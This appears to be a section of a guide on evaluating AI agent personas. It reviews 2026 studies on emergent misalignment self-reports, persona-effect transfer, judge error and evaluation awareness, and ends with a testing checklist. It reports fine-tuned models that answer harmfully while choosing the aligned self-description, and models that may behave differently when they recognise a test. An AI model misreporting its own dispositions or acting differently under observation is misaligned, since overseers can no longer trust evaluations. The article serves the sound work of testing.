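Asking the agent whether it always runs the tests takes much less work than reading its logs. Earlier research had found that models trained on harmful data also rated themselves as more harmful, which suggested that such questions could detect the problem. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, April 2026) found that whether models rate themselves this way depends on the training data.

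In one study, researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each copy 350 sensitive questions. They also showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, sports or medical advice | 96% to 100% | 87% to 93% |
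| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The researchers call the models in the first row coherent personas, because their self-descriptions match their behaviour. They call the others inverted personas. Anyone who relied on the self-descriptions would have approved some of the most harmful models. The same division appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, but less sharply.

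The last column counts a question if any of its ten answers was harmful, so its figure can be much higher than the share of answers that were harmful. A model that answered harmfully 20% of the time, independently on each try, would score 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A single run can therefore miss faults that would appear with repeated use.

Weckauff and colleagues also tested the models by showing each one its own answer and an alternative, then asking which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14%. Each pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer, so the model was usually picking the harmless one, whether or not it was its own, and its choices were a poor guide to its behaviour. It may have failed to recognise its own writing, or it may have been answering as an aligned assistant would.

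Only one copy of each model was trained on each dataset, and nobody yet knows which property of the data separates the two groups. So even if a company confirms that self-description works for one fine-tuned agent, it can't assume the same for the next.

### Transfer that comes from refitting

The company may want to save money by using its old model's results to predict how personas will affect a new model. It measures the new model under a few personas, adjusts the old pattern to fit those measurements, and finds that the predictions are good. The predictions could be good only because of the adjustment, with the old model's results adding nothing.

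*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* separates the two possibilities. For a question with two possible answers, it measures how far a model's preference shifts when one attribute of the persona changes. If x is that shift before training and y is the shift afterwards, the simplest prediction is

y = g × x

where g is a single multiplier for every attribute. A richer prediction gives each combination of attribute and task its own multiplier, or gain. The researchers borrowed the pattern of gains from one model and applied it to another, fitting one extra number to adjust its overall strength. They compared this with the single multiplier, also fitted to the new model, and scored both on new questions.

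The borrowed pattern did worse in 40 of the 42 transfers between models, and significantly worse in 29. The results for OLMo-3 are the clearest. They are in points, each equal to 1% of the total squared size of the effects being predicted.

| Prediction for OLMo-3 | Compared with a single multiplier |
|---|---|
| Borrowed gains, one number fitted to OLMo-3 | −1.8 |
| Borrowed gains, two numbers fitted to OLMo-3 | +0.2 |
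| Gains learned from OLMo-3 itself | +3.1 |

OLMo-3 had a pattern worth learning, but the other models' patterns didn't capture it. Fitting a second number let the prediction ignore another model's pattern where it didn't help. This removed the losses, but the median benefit across all 42 transfers was then only 0.03 points. If the researchers had compared the adjusted prediction with no prediction at all, the transfer would have looked successful.

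Similar-looking patterns can mislead in the same way. When the researchers changed the prompt's wording and examples but kept the same model, the old and new gains correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. After they subtracted the average gain from each set, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Suppose, for example, that three attributes have gains of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 under one prompt and 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8 under another. Without subtracting the average, the correlation is 0.996, because all six numbers are close to 3. After subtracting it, the correlation is −0.5. The high correlation shows only that both prompts roughly triple the effects, not which attributes matter most.

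Old measurements often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt changed, and a separate set of 16 attributes carried over well between five country settings. Rewording did more damage. For Qwen3, the old effects explained only 28% of the new ones when the researchers reused them unchanged, but 81% when they scaled them all by a single multiplier, so the rewording had mostly changed the strength of the effects.

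These findings are about how strongly personas shift a choice between two answers in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not about whether a trained habit survives. The same mistake could happen with habits, as it could when GPT-6 refitted the Strategist programs to each new benchmark. Testers can guard against it by giving a simple baseline the same data from the new model, then comparing its predictions with those based on the old results, using cases that neither has used. The old results have carried over only to the extent that predictions based on them beat the baseline.

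### Judges that make mistakes

The choice of judge can change a measured rate several times over, as Mukherjee and colleagues found with unsafe advice. Even a fairly accurate judge distorts a comparison between personas. Its reported rate is

reported rate = true rate × share of faults it catches + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers it wrongly flags

Suppose the judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If the true fault rates are 20% under the training persona and 2% under the others, the judge will flag 20% and 6.5% of answers. The measured narrowness is then 13.5 points instead of 18. The distortion can be worse if the judge's accuracy varies between personas, for example if it wrongly flags a pirate persona's insults as hostility.

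Using a fine-tuned copy of the model under test as the judge is risky. Weckauff and colleagues had their six harmful models rate one another's answers, and all six tended to overestimate the harm in harmless answers and underestimate it in harmful ones. This might be partly a general tendency to choose middling scores, but such errors would hide differences between personas whatever their cause.

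Answers that the judge can't score can also distort the result. One of Costa and Vicente's alignment scores for Qwen3.5 is based on 140 of 240 answers. If 42 of those were harmful, the reported rate would be 30%, but the rate among all 240 could be anywhere from 17.5% to 59%, depending on the 100 unscored answers. They left out DeepSeek-V3.1 after its fine-tuned copies answered most questions with code. Testers should report the number of unscored answers under each persona, and have people label a sample from each persona without seeing which persona or model produced the answers.

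### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its context suggests that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias a result in either direction. The model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

Models' internal activity differs between test prompts and ordinary ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple probe of that activity told the two apart better than chance in all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, mattered more to evaluation awareness than model size. Clues that a prompt is a test include a rigid question format, a benchmark that the model remembers from training and, according to *Evaluation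 Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), signs in the context that someone is testing a particular ability.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

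Some personas probably look more like a test than others. A customer might ask for a terse coding agent, but an agent told to fix a payroll bug as a medieval angel has good evidence that it is being tested. If it then runs the software tests more carefully, the persona will seem to have caused a difference that came from the artificial set-up. Using real customer prompts and real jobs reduces this risk. Once the agent is in use, the company can compare its logs with the test results for the same personas.

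### Checklist

Before relying on a persona test, the company should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Did some runs use the formats, topics and system prompts of the training data, including any inoculation prompt?
- Did the untrained model go through the same runs?
- Did the agent work in the harness and with the full prompt that customers will use?
- Did the manipulation check take place after the latest round of training?
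- Does the score come from what the agent did?
- Did any prediction based on an older model beat a simple baseline fitted to the same new data?
- Have people checked the judge under each persona and counted the answers it couldn't score?
- Do the prompts and jobs look like real use?
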